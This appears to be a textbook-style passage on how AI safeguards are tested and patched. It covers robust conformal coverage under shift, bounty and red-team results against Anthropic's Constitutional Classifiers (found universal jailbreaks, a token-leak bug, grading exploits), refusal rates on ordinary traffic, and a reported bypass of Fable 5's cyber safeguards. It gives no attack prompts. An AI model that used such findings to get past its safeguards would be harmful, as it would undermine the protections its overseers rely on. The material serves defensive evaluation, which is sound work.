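A system can also report its uncertainty, as when a model that estimates a delivery's value gives a range. Conformal prediction, a standard way to set the width, measures the model's errors on data it did not train on and makes the range wide enough to cover, say, 95% of them. New deliveries from the same distribution then fall within their ranges at least 95% of the time. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, tested this on nine data sets and found that even small shifts in the inputs often lowered the coverage, sometimes by a lot.

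Their solution is to aim for a higher coverage β on the old data, so that enough remains after any shift of a limited size. If r limits Pearson's chi-squared divergence, the lowest possible coverage after the shift is

β − √(r × β × (1 − β))

After the firm takes over a smaller company, its mix of invoices has a divergence of about 0.35 from the past mix. To keep 95% coverage under any shift of that size, the firm needs a β of 99.4%. In the earlier delivery example, the rule that used only the order had a mean squared error of 10. If its errors follow a normal distribution, the range has to widen from ±6.2 to ±8.7. If the shift is larger than planned, with a divergence of 1, coverage is still at least 92%.

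Cauchois and colleagues prove that this works for any model, apart from a small loss of coverage that shrinks as the data grow. They also suggest ways to estimate r from existing data, but call the approach heuristic. Past variation is weak evidence of what an attacker will do. Coverage is also an average over all cases, so if 500 of 10,000 monthly deliveries fall outside their ranges, as they may, those 500 could include every delivery from one dishonest supplier.

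### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the most heavily tested safeguards for language models. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first design. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses it to generate example requests and answers, and the developers have these translated and rephrased for variety. The developers then train two classifiers on the examples. One checks the user's request, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and stops the answer if the score gets too high.

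For the main test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated. They explained the system's architecture to them and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for detail as answers from a model without safeguards. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports, none of which contained a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions.

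They did find a fault outside the classifiers, a software error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The participants with the best results had also mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, which suggests that some of their answers were less useful than their scores implied.

But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy. An improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. It reduced the success rate of a set of automatically generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. At that point, people had spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, but the improved version had mainly faced automated tests.

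In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a practical version for a week by trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

The first test had not ruled this out, even if we ignore the differences between the systems. When none of 183 people succeed, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar people who would succeed is 1.6%, which is higher than four out of 339 (1.2%). The challenge was also easier than a real attack in two ways: a grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week.

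*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which uses an exchange classifier that reads an answer together with the request that led to it. A first classifier, which needs much less computing power, screens all traffic and passes on only what looks suspicious. In the final version, this first classifier is a probe, which takes a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model computes anyway. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

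The table compares the versions. A serious flaw is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Version | Serious flaws found | Testers' queries | Flaws per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Extra computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
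| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in compute is clear, but the improvement in security is less certain because the final version's rate is based on a single flaw. At the 2025 design's rate, testers would have expected 3.7 flaws in 198,000 queries and would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation treats queries as independent, which they are not.

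No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version without the probe. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. No tester found one for the final version in about 1,700 hours of testing.

The final refusal rate of 0.05% is 87% lower than the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, which is the drop Anthropic reports, but about 32% lower than the 0.073% in the table. The two intermediate versions refused less often than the final one.

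Anthropic's newer models have broader safeguards, which also cover cybersecurity. At Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Anthropic reported that these safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05%, because a session can contain many queries. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. It also reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, though the significance of that finding depends on how hard people had looked for one.

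### When to test again

A test result applies to one version of a system and one shift set. The firm should repeat the test when either changes:

- It changes the model, its instructions, its tools or a threshold.
- An invoice arrives from outside the shift set, such as the first of type E, or type D rises above its assumed maximum.
- Losses exceed the guaranteed limit, or somebody reports a way past the checker.
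- Attackers gain a new tool or a stronger motive, for example because the firm raises its payment limit.

Changes that make a system more convenient also need retesting. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the system then passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but did not publish how many it missed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change made attacks easier.

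Reported flaws differ in urgency. Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak's rating can change even if the model does not. In one hypothetical example, a jailbreak lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when nobody else could find the flaw. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

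### How fast a patch must arrive

A patch deters attackers if it arrives before they can recover what they spent on finding the flaw. In the earlier example, they spent $2,000. If the flaw brings in $100 a day from each firm that uses the checker, an attacker with one target needs 20 days to break even, and an attacker with 50 targets needs less than ten hours.

Few developers can write and test a patch in ten hours, so the firm needs a stopgap. It could send every invoice of the affected type to a clerk as soon as it learns of the flaw. That would cost about $50 a month for type D but $35,000 for type A, so the firm might prefer to delay type A payments instead.

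Fable 5 shows how long a repair can take. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and within days the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days. If the flaw had been serious and the model had stayed online, attackers could have used the flaw for most of that time.

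### Why a patch does not restore a guarantee

The 99% figure applies to one known method. A guarantee also has to cover methods nobody has reported, and finding one flaw is evidence that there are others.

The firm can estimate how many flaws remain by having two teams search independently. Suppose the first team finds ten flaws, the second finds eight, and two of these are the same. The second team found two of the first team's ten, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all flaws, there are about 8 / 0.2 = 40 in total. The teams have found 16 different flaws, so about 24 remain after the firm has patched everything they reported. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to miss the flaws that are hard to find.

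A patch can also introduce new flaws, as when retraining lowered the checker's errors on types B and C but raised them on type D. Rerunning old attacks helps check that a repair works, but the patched checker also needs new adaptive testing. Until then, the firm can rely on the payment service's monthly limit, which does not depend on the checker.
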